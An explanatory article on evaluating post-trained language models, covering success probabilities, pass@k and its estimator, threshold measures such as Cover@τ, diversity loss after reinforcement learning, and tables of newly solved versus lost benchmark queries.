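# Measuring whether post-training improved a model's ability to solve tasks

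## Queries, samples and what a before-and-after comparison measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training is the training that follows, which developers use to make the model follow instructions, write working code or solve mathematics problems. They usually judge the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks called queries. A program or model called the grader marks each answer right or wrong. The developer runs the benchmark before and after post-training and compares the share of correct answers.

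Post-training can raise benchmark scores substantially. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second version kept most of the pretraining but revised the post-training, and the model's average over popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. That increase does not show whether the second version can solve queries that the first could not, or whether it more often solves queries that the first already got right some of the time.

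Researchers disagree about whether post-training gives a model new abilities or draws out abilities it already has from pretraining. Lambert calls the second position the elicitation view, and he thinks it will probably hold only for light post-training, not for the compute-heavy kind behind the strongest models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether reinforcement learning produces new reasoning abilities or makes better use of reasoning patterns the model had from the start. The difference may not matter to a user who wants one right answer, but it matters to someone deciding whether more of the same training will help the model solve harder problems.

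### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token. That token joins the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position given everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a query x is therefore a product over its T tokens:

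P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A sample is one complete answer drawn in this way. Two samples for the same query can diverge at any token, and from then on the model is continuing two different texts. One may contain the right equation and the other a wrong one, or both may follow the same plan but one has an arithmetic error. The same model can therefore answer the same query correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

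Two settings reshape the probabilities before the draw. The first is temperature, t, which divides every logit u:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token. The other setting is top-p truncation, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced as nucleus sampling. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The paper proposed this because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens, which together are sampled often enough to make the text incoherent.

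A made-up step with three candidate tokens shows the effect:

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that token C opens the only line of reasoning that leads to the right answer. The model samples it 4% of the time at temperature 1, about 0.3% of the time at temperature 0.5, and never with top-p at 0.95. The model's weights are the same in all three cases. So a claim that a model can or cannot solve a query is only definite for fixed sampling settings, and a before-and-after comparison needs the same settings on both sides. Yue and colleagues, for instance, sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 both before and after training.

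### The success probability of a query

The success probability of a query is the chance that a single sample is correct, given a fixed model, prompt and decoding settings. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, write it as the sum of the probabilities that the model gives to all the answers the grader would accept. There may be a great many such answers, since a correct solution can take many routes and wordings. Here, p is the success probability under the base model, meaning the model before the post-training under study, even if it had other training earlier. The success probability of the same query under the post-trained model is q.

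Evaluators have to estimate p from samples, because computing it directly would mean grading every answer the model could give. Each graded sample is 1 (correct) with probability p and 0 otherwise. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) describes the usual method of drawing K independent samples and averaging their grades. The average is an unbiased estimate of p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/K), which is about 0.07 when p = 0.5 and K = 50. A small K also limits the estimate to a few possible values. As Chen and colleagues point out, eight samples can only give 0/8, 1/8 and so on up to 8/8.

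Benchmark accuracy is the mean of these probabilities. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, model a benchmark as a set of n queries, each with its own pᵢ, and treat every graded answer to query i as a flip of that query's coin. The quantity that the benchmark score estimates is then

accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

which the literature also calls pass@1.

Many of the pᵢ often lie between 0 and 1, so the mean is not simply the share of queries that the model can solve. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 samples per query at temperature 0.7 from four open models from 2024 with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The success probabilities were spread from 0 to 1 on MMLU-Pro (exam questions across many subjects), IFEval (following formatting instructions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning over stories). GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was the only benchmark where they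 clustered near 0 and 1. Newer models behave similarly on harder work. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 separate attempts at each of a set of tasks in a computer terminal. Tmax-9B, a small model, succeeded on 55.1% of single attempts on average but solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once.

Because the model solves many queries only some of the time, very different changes can produce the same rise in mean accuracy. Suppose accuracy on a benchmark of 100 queries goes from 40% to 60%. One possibility is that the chance of solving each query rose from p = 0.4 to q = 0.6, so the base model could already solve all 100 and training made it more reliable. Another is that the base model had p = 1 on 40 queries and p = 0 on the other 60, and training raised 20 of those 60 to q = 1. Both cases give the same two scores, and adding more queries of the same kind would only make the estimates of those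 two averages more precise.

### Kinds of post-training

Whether post-training is likely to improve a model's ability depends partly on what the model receives during training. Five training methods are common, and developers often apply several of them in sequence.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers token by token. Lambert credits it mainly with teaching the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies the same procedure to the model's own output. The developer draws several samples per query, scores them, and trains on the best, so the training set contains only answers the model had already produced. Distillation instead takes the example answers from a stronger model, or trains the weaker model to match the stronger one's token probabilities. This can expose the weaker model to lines of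 reasoning that it would hardly ever have sampled itself.

Preference training starts from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a scoring model to these pairs, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Lambert says these methods mostly shape style and improve capability less.

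Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model samples several answers to each training query, an automatic check (a comparison with the known result, or a set of unit tests for code) supplies the reward, and the update makes correct samples more likely and incorrect ones less likely. If the samples for a query are all correct or all incorrect, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that query. Many developers therefore filter their queries before training. Lambert describes the common practice of drawing, for example, 16 samples per query and keeping only queries that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The model then trains only on queries it could already solve sometimes, so any new ability to solve queries it previously couldn't must carry over from practice on easier ones.

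### One answer per query, or many

Many benchmark scores are based on a single answer per query, often from greedy decoding (temperature 0). Greedy decoding takes little compute and in principle always returns the same answer. However, it reduces the model's probability of answering a query correctly to a pass or a fail.

Suppose that, at one token in its answer to a query, a model picks either a method that works, with probability 0.4, or one that fails, with probability 0.6, and carries out either without error. Its success probability p is 0.4, but greedy decoding always picks the failing method and scores 0. If training raises the probability of the working method to 0.6, greedy decoding always picks that method and scores 1. A query on which p rose from 0 to 1 would give the same greedy results. Taking one random sample per query before and after training does not help much either. A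 wrong answer followed by a right one has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the first query and 1 for the second, so seeing that result once is not enough to tell them apart. Ten samples from the base model would nearly always distinguish the two queries, because a query with p = 0.4 yields at least one correct answer in ten with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.994. A query with p = 0.01 would need far more samples. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five samples per query for the same reason, that a single failure may be due to chance.

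*PROOF-Gen* (2026) fine-tuned two models on tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, and selected the tasks that went from no passes in three runs at temperature 0 to at least two passes in three. It then ran each of these tasks ten times at temperature 1. Before fine-tuning, the success rates were close to zero almost everywhere, so most of these tasks had not simply moved from a rate of 0.4 to 0.6. After fine-tuning, the rates varied widely, and for the Qwen model they averaged 54.1% over 46 tasks. The gains were real, but much smaller than the change from 0 to 1 that the greedy results suggested. Ten runs also cannot distinguish a base rate of zero from one of a few per cent, and the tasks had been selected because they had improved.

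Greedy scores can also differ from the sampled average over a whole benchmark. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reported a notable gap on most of the benchmarks it covered, usually in favour of greedy decoding. In later results from Zhang and colleagues, the direction depends on the benchmark. All four models did better with greedy decoding on IFEval and worse with it on MuSR, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% greedy and 29.0% sampled. If post-training changes the gap between the two, the greedy score can change by a different amount than the average success probability.

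Greedy decoding isn't reliably deterministic either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that drew 1,000 answers to one prompt from a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City" as Richard Feynman's birthplace. The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers of limited precision, which slightly changes the rounding and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same.

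Outsiders cannot request greedy decoding from some current models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, the interface rejects any temperature other than the default from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, and temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. Lambert also notes that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, need a temperature above zero to reach their best scores. Repeated sampling takes more compute, but it measures the model as people use it and gives estimates of p and q for each query.

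### What can raise a score

A higher score after post-training can come from several sources, and a single training run may mix them.

- New ability: the base model had no realistic chance of solving some queries, and the post-trained model solves them.
- Greater reliability: p was already well above zero, and q is higher.
- Changed confidence or style: training has concentrated the model's probability on fewer answers, much as a lower temperature would, or has changed how it likes to write, and the score has moved along with that.
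- Answer format: the base model often reached the right answer but gave it in a form that the grader did not accept. Lambert shows a pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It begins with "George W. Bush" and then runs on into unrelated web text, which a strict grader could well mark wrong.
- Chance: the second set of samples happened to come out better. When Zhang and colleagues scored Qwen 2.5 7B on the 756 queries of MuSR with one sample each, the best and worst runs were 8.3 percentage points apart, with no training in between.

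## What it means to say a model can solve a query

Knowing the success probability p of a query does not settle whether the model can solve it. Researchers draw the line in at least four ways:

- The greedy answer (temperature 0) is correct.
- At least one of k samples is correct.
- The success probability p is at or above a threshold.
- The most common final answer among many samples is correct. A stricter version requires more than half of the samples to be correct, which with enough samples is the same as p > 0.5.

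These can disagree on a single query. Suppose a model starts a maths query by choosing one of three methods: A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3 and C with 0.3. Method B always gives the right answer. Methods A and C always lead to an arithmetic error and end in one of seven wrong answers, each with an overall probability of 0.1.

| Definition | Can the model solve the query? |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer correct | No, because greedy decoding follows method A |
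| At least 1 of 16 samples correct | Yes, with probability 0.997 |
| p ≥ 0.2 | Yes |
| p ≥ 0.5 | No |
| Most common answer correct | Yes, 0.3 against 0.1 for each wrong answer |

The disagreement is large on real benchmarks too. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for each of the 500 competition maths queries in MATH-500. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Only 20% of the queries had p above one half, but the most common answer was correct for 45%, and 88% had at least one correct sample. Many more queries counted as solved under voting than under p > 0.5 because, as in the made-up example, the wrong answers were scattered, so a correct answer could win the vote with well under half of the samples.

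### pass@k and its estimator

Most work on whether post-training adds ability uses the second definition. One sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the pass@k of a benchmark is the mean of this over its queries. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the model and settings stay fixed. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions and found almost no variation in each query's success rate beyond ordinary sampling noise.

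Averaging over queries before applying the formula can give the wrong pass@k. Suppose a model has p = 1 on half of the queries and p = 0 on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.5, and its pass@4 is also 0.5 because extra samples don't help on either half. Applying the formula to the average accuracy would give 0.94.

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k. The obvious way is to draw k samples per query and count the queries with at least one success, but this is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex models, drew a larger number n of samples per query (200, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and used

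estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. Any such subset is itself a set of k independent samples from the model, so it is all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average over subsets has the same expected value, which makes the estimator unbiased.

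With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, the estimator gives 1 − 56/252 = 0.778, while the shortcut of replacing p with c/n gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing five times from the same ten samples with replacement, so some of the five tries may be repeats.

The shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, although one pair of numbers is not enough to show this. Suppose the true p is 0.2, so pass@5 is 0.672. If an evaluator repeated the ten-sample experiment many times, c would be 2 in about 30% of the runs, and the shortcut would be exactly right. But c would be 0 or 1 in another 38%, where the shortcut gives 0 or 0.41, and the overestimates in runs with more successes are too small to offset this. Averaged over all runs, the shortcut gives 0.594 and the unbiased estimator 0.672. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times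 k. An evaluator who used the shortcut with 200 samples from one model and 50 from the other would therefore favour the first.

The unbiased estimator can still be noisy, particularly when k is close to n. At k = n it can only return 0 or 1 for each query. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ranked eleven models on four sets of competition maths queries, with up to 80 samples per query. On one set, rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 needed about 70 samples to stabilise, while rankings by estimated success probability needed 44. On two other sets, the pass@k rankings often failed to stabilise. The paper recommends reporting the estimated mean success probability with an interval. But under the paper's default assumptions, that estimate ranks models exactly as ordinary accuracy does, and the reference ranking was also by accuracy. Some of the apparent instability may therefore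 arise because pass@8 ranks models by a different property.

### How quickly pass@k saturates

| p | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 72% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

When a model's probability p of answering a query correctly is small, it needs about 0.7/p samples for an even chance of at least one correct answer and about 3/p for a 95% chance. At k = 256, pass@k mostly separates queries with p below about 0.01 from the rest. If training raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, any user would notice the improvement, but pass@256 stays at almost exactly 1.

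*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* applies this to reinforcement learning, where developers often draw eight samples per training query. If one of the eight is correct and p really is 1/8, pass@256 is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, so further training on that query can't improve pass@256. The paper then treats every query with one success in eight as saturated, which is a little too strong. A query with p = 0.005 produces at least one success in eight about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

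### Curves that cross

Because of saturation, the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. For example, suppose that on a benchmark of two queries, the base model has p = 0.1 on both, while the trained model has q = 0.9 on one and q = 0 on the other.

| k | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
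| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The post-trained model does clearly better than the base model at k = 1 and clearly worse at k = 64. A user who wants one answer should therefore prefer the post-trained model, while someone who can check 64 answers automatically should prefer the base model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use two-query curves like these in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* to explain why base models have overtaken their RL-trained versions at large k in several experiments. On their account, training raises the success probability towards 1 on some queries and lowers it on others.

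### Does pass@k at large k measure capability?

*AGPO* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning method, describes pass@k as the widely adopted measure of a model's "reasoning capability boundary". Yue and colleagues give the main argument for this use. Greedy and average scores can miss a query that the model solves only occasionally, and voting can miss it when a wrong answer is more common. They therefore treat a query as within the model's potential if any of the k samples is correct, and argue that training that really improves reasoning should increase the number of such queries.

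One objection is that with a large enough k, almost any query counts as solved. Sampling at a temperature above zero without truncation gives every token some probability, so p is never zero if a correct answer fits within the length limit, and pass@k tends to 1 for every model. This already matters at the sample budgets researchers use. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) cite Pythia-160M, a very small model that solved 0.27% of the queries in the MATH benchmark with one sample and 57% with 10,000. For comparison, they listed the most common answers in the benchmark's training set and submitted the same list for every query. The first 1,000 answers on the list included the right one for 73% of test queries, more than any Pythia model solved with 1,000 samples. Llama-3-70B, a far stronger model, reached 97%, but ten of its samples topped up with answers from the list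 reached 91%.

Yue and colleagues accept that an astronomically large k would make the measure meaningless, but reply that their base models found correct answers at k = 128 or 1,024. They also point out that a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck. This reply is convincing for code, but whether it holds for short answers depends on how many answers are plausible. If a query has 30 possible answers, random guessing succeeds 89% of the time at k = 64. That k is far too large for such a query, though it may be fine for one that asks for a working program. To address this, Yona and colleagues propose reporting pass@k relative to the guessing baseline.

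A more practical complaint is that pass@k assumes a perfect checker, while no user draws 256 samples and picks out the correct one. Codex-S, a fine-tuned version of Codex, solved 37.7% of its programming queries with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when unit tests selected the answer, but only 44.5% when the answer was the sample with the highest average token probability. As Bay and Yearick argue, a developer can use rare correct answers only where a sound checker exists, and most applications don't have one.

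Some systems do depend on repeated attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) lists search, code execution and repair among them. Rare successes also matter to a developer planning more reinforcement learning, because the training can reinforce only correct answers that the model samples. Zhou calculates that if each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer. A model that loses those rare successes may serve its current users just as well but be harder to improve.

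Whether training appears to have helped can also depend on k. In the two-query example, training helps at k = 6 and hurts at k = 7. Evaluators can avoid picking k to suit the results by choosing it beforehand and giving a reason, such as the number of attempts the intended system will make. Reporting the whole curve of pass@k against k is better still. Zhou reports k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and treats the change in pass@256 as meaningful only alongside pass@1. Even a whole curve applies to only one temperature, and the best temperature can vary with k. For one Codex model, it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100.

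Pass@k curves can also express the difference between two models in samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and found that curves from models of one family had similar shapes, shifted sideways. One model's advantage over another is then how many times fewer samples it needs to reach the same pass@k. This measure doesn't work when post-training makes the curves cross, because no sideways shift turns one into the other. A pass@k curve also doesn't show which queries a model can solve. If the post-trained model in the example had q = 0 on the first query and 0.9 on the second, instead of the reverse, its curve would be identical.

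### Thresholds and reliability

Several alternatives ask how often the model succeeds on a query, and not only whether it ever does. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose Cover@τ, the share of queries with a success probability of at least τ. In the two-query example, the base model has a Cover@0.05 of 100% and a Cover@0.5 of zero, while the post-trained model has 50% at both. The paper also proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

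pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1 every threshold has equal weight, which gives ordinary accuracy. At k = 64, 96% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@64 contains almost no information about reliability.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning algorithms and tested it on queries unlike the training ones. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and a variant called GSPO had almost equal accuracies, at 17.9% and 18.0%. But GRPO scored higher on Cover@0.2 (22.7% to 20.3%), and GSPO scored higher on Cover@0.8 (15.4% to 12.0%). So the choice of τ can decide a comparison just as the choice of k can, and again the whole curve is more informative. A threshold of 0.2 excludes queries that the model solves only by guessing randomly among 30 answers, but it also excludes queries for which the model finds a sound derivation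 3% of the time.

Other measures fix the number of samples and require more of them to be correct. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) introduced G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a set share of k samples is correct. The strictest version requires all k to be correct, which has probability pᵏ. If each sample has a 0.9 chance of being correct, all eight samples are correct only 43% of the time. This version suits a system that must work on every run, but it is a poor way to tell whether training made the model able to solve a hard query.

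Whether a gain in reliability counts as a new ability can depend on where the lower threshold is set. Wang and colleagues class a query as beyond the model if p is below about 0.023, as feasible if p is at least 0.125, and as transitional in between. They consider a query that needs five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, p is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, p becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. By their definition the model has gained a capability, although training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. But with 1,024 samples, the base model would have solved the same query about 92% of the time, so by Yue and colleagues' definition the query was already within reach. Zhou also sets a much lower boundary than Wang and colleagues, classing a query as out of reach if its pass@256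 is at most 0.4, which corresponds to p of about 0.002.

I think this accounts for part of the disagreement over whether post-training creates abilities.

Two researchers who agree on every success probability before and after training can still disagree about whether the model learned to solve anything new if they allow it different numbers of attempts.

### What pass@k leaves out

All these definitions depend only on how often the samples are correct. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, tested the common assumption that pass@k also reveals a loss of diversity. In principle, a model can lose diversity without any change in pass@k, because two models with the same p have the same pass@k at every k, even if one always writes the same solution and the other writes many.

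Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on 1,500 grade-school maths queries from GSM8K, limited to those the model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. One method was GRPO, another was rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight, and a third added a penalty for drifting from the base model's token probabilities. Each method had three training runs with different random seeds. The evaluation used 100 held-out GSM8K queries, with 32 samples per query at temperature 1.

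The researchers measured diversity by the number of distinct final answers per query and by entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more options. The first three rows below give the change during training, and the rest give final scores.

| Measure | GRPO | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −0.055 | +0.028 | +0.032 |
| Answer entropy | −0.164 | +0.091 | +0.082 |
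| Distinct answers per query | −1.30 | +0.56 | +0.52 |
| pass@1 | 0.634 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| pass@8 | 0.914 | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| pass@32 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.967 |

Diversity fell in every GRPO run and rose in every rejection-sampling run. GRPO was clearly ahead on pass@1, but the differences at k = 8 and k = 32 were within the noise. The experiment could have missed a real difference of two or three percentage points at those values of k.

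Part of the diversity gap comes from accuracy. Each GSM8K query has one right answer, so a model that is right more often has fewer chances to produce different wrong ones. Rath and colleagues therefore looked at correct solutions alone and measured the share of three-word sequences that were unique. GRPO's share was 15% lower than that of rejection sampling, and 14% lower after they cut the solutions to equal length. When they compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap was only 2% to 3%. The check on correct solutions is the best evidence that GRPO narrowed the model's range of solutions, though it covers two runs per method because a logging fault destroyed data from the third. A steady pass@32 is therefore poor evidence that the model still has several ways of solving the queries it can solve, although these results don't cast doubt on pass@k as a measure of which queries those are.

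GSM8K scores were close to the maximum at k = 32, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 100 of the hardest MATH-500 queries, with 16 samples each. Pass@1 was 0.20 to 0.23 and pass@16 stayed below 0.67. GRPO again beat rejection sampling at k = 1 and k = 2, but from k = 4 onward the difference was within the noise.

On the same hard queries, the base model scored above every trained model at every k. Both kinds of rejection sampling were 3 to 3.5 points below it at k = 1, 2 and 4, more than chance would explain. GRPO was 0.7 points below it at k = 1 and 3.7 points below at k = 16, but with only 100 queries these differences could be chance. GRPO made a real gain on easier queries, raising pass@1 by about 5 points on GSM8K and 3 points on the easiest MATH-500 levels, which it had not trained on. On the hard queries, it led rejection sampling because it lost less relative to the base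 model. Comparing only the trained models would have made that lead look like an improvement.

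## Counting newly solved and lost queries

Benchmark scores and pass@k curves are averages over queries, so neither shows which queries changed. To find out, an evaluator can choose one definition of solved, apply it to every query before and after post-training, and sort the queries into four groups. A made-up benchmark of 100 queries might give this table:

| | Solved after | Not solved after |
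|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 40 (kept) | 10 (lost) |
| Not solved before | 12 (newly solved) | 38 (never solved) |

The base model solves 40 + 10 = 50 queries and the post-trained model solves 40 + 12 = 52. The kept queries count towards both scores and cancel out, so

change in score = share newly solved − share lost

which is 12% − 10%, or 2 points. The same rise from 50% to 52% could also come from gaining 2 queries and losing none, or from gaining 50 and losing 48. In general, if the score goes from a to b, the lost share can be anything from max(a − b, 0) up to the smaller of a and 1 − b.

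Two models with similarly high accuracy can still disagree on many cases. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of replacing a classifier that has 90% accuracy with one that has 91%. At best, the replacement corrects 1% of the cases and breaks none. At worst, it corrects 10% and breaks 9%, so the two models disagree on 19% of the cases.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. On one part of the LiveBench benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 queries before training and 12 after, but only 10 queries were in both sets.

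A falling score can hide gains in the same way. In their 2026 paper on diversity collapse, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition maths queries. Between the fifth pass and the last, the model's average pass@256 on two harder benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During this kind of training, some queries that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the model lost more queries than it gained, so the average fell.

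### All queries, or only those that could change

The rates above divide by all queries. That makes them easy to compare with the score, but it also makes them depend on how much room the base model left. A model that starts at 95% can't newly solve more than 5% of the benchmark, however good the training. The alternative is to divide by the queries that could have changed:

- Newly solved rate = newly solved / (newly solved + never solved)
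- Lost rate = lost / (kept + lost)

In the made-up table, these are 12/50 = 24% and 10/50 = 20%. The first estimates the chance that the trained model solves a query the base model fails, and the second estimates the chance that it fails a query the base model solves.

Rates with different denominators cannot be subtracted from each other, as one of the comparisons by Wu and colleagues shows. They drew 256 samples per query from a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a query as solved if any sample was correct:

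| | Solved after | Not solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 761 | 104 |
| Not solved before | 83 | 599 |

The model solved 21 fewer queries after training than before, even though it newly solved 12.2% of the queries it had previously failed and lost only 12.0% of those it had previously solved. Because these percentages have different denominators, the change in the score has to be calculated from shares of all 1,547 queries, which are 5.4% newly solved and 6.7% lost. Readers can calculate both pairs of rates if the report gives the number of queries solved both times, failed both times, newly solved and lost.

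Wu and colleagues use a third denominator for gains, the number of queries that the trained model solves. For OLMo this gives 83/844, or 9.8%. This ratio measures how much of the trained model's coverage is new, but it will be small when the base model was already strong. Another of their models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, newly solved 48 queries, which is 2.0% of the 2,436 it solved after training but 5.7% of the 841 its base model had failed.

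### The graded version

A two-by-two table needs a line between solved and not solved, and the result can depend heavily on where the evaluator draws it. The graded version avoids this by using the success probabilities themselves. With n queries,

gain = (1/n) × Σ max(qᵢ − pᵢ, 0)

loss = (1/n) × Σ max(pᵢ − qᵢ, 0)

For each query, at least one of the two terms is zero, and the first minus the second is always qᵢ − pᵢ. Gain minus loss is therefore the mean of q minus the mean of p, which is the change in pass@1.

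Here is an example with ten queries and 16 samples per query before and after training. The middle columns use two definitions of "solved", and the last column shows the change in the number of correct samples.

| Query | Correct before | Correct after | Solved = at least 1 of 16 | Solved = at least 8 of 16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Newly solved | Never solved | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | Newly solved | Newly solved | +9 |
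| 3 | 0 | 0 | Never solved | Never solved | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Lost | Never solved | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 14 | Kept | Newly solved | +12 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | Kept | Newly solved | +8 |
| 7 | 8 | 15 | Kept | Kept | +7 |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | Kept | Lost | −9 |
| 9 | 15 | 16 | Kept | Kept | +1 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 | Kept | Kept | −6 |

The increases add up to 38 of the 160 samples and the decreases to 16, so the graded gain is 23.8% and the graded loss is 10.0%. Pass@1 rises by the difference, from 36.3% to 50.0%. If a query counts as solved when at least one sample is correct, the model newly solved two queries and lost one. If at least eight must be correct, it newly solved three and lost one, which is not the query lost under the first threshold.

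The graded and one-success results differ most on query 8. Its success rate fell from 12/16 to 3/16, which accounts for more than half of the graded loss, but it counts as unchanged under the one-success definition. Query 4 counts as lost under that definition because of a single sample.

The graded version counts gains in reliability but does not separate them from newly solved queries. Only 10 of the 38 extra correct samples come from queries 1 and 2, which the base model never solved in 16 attempts. The other 28 come from queries that it already solved some of the time. A rise from 0 to 0.1 adds as much to the graded gain as a rise from 0.9 to 1, so a large graded gain may come entirely from improved reliability. Chance differences between the two sets of samples also inflate both the gain and the loss. An evaluator needs the binary table to tell whether new queries became solvable, but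 the graded totals better describe how much the training will help or hurt someone who draws one answer.

*KARL* (2026), which trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air as an agent, uses three groups instead of two: queries solved in all 16 attempts, in some, and in none. This separates queries the model began to solve every time from those it began to solve at all, although one sample would still be enough to move query 9 above to a different group. The developers trained only on the middle group, so improvement on the other two cannot come from practice on those queries.

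The paper also reports that, on average, the trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. It concludes that the trained model solves problems that the base model cannot solve in sixteen attempts. The averages alone don't establish this, because the trained model could be more reliable on queries that the base model only sometimes solves in sixteen attempts. Individual queries that move out of the group with no correct attempts are more direct evidence.

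Matching queries also lets researchers study which ones improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that separate reinforcement learning runs share many of their per-query gains, so chance alone doesn't explain them. It also cites earlier work in which queries with the same base success rate had different success rates after training, and the differences reappeared when the researchers compared separate halves of the samples. A query's base success rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much training will improve it.

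### Where the method comes from

Researchers were counting changes case by case before language models were post-trained. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) credits a 2016 paper by Cormier and colleagues with defining churn, the share of cases on which two models give different predictions. The 2021 paper proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, but otherwise we can't infer churn from accuracy. Churn differs slightly from the number of queries that change groups in the table, because two different wrong answers count as churn even though neither model solved the query.

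In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms negative flip, for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and positive flip, for the reverse. They were concerned about software that depends on a model. For example, users notice when a new version of a photo manager mislabels pictures that the old version labelled correctly, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

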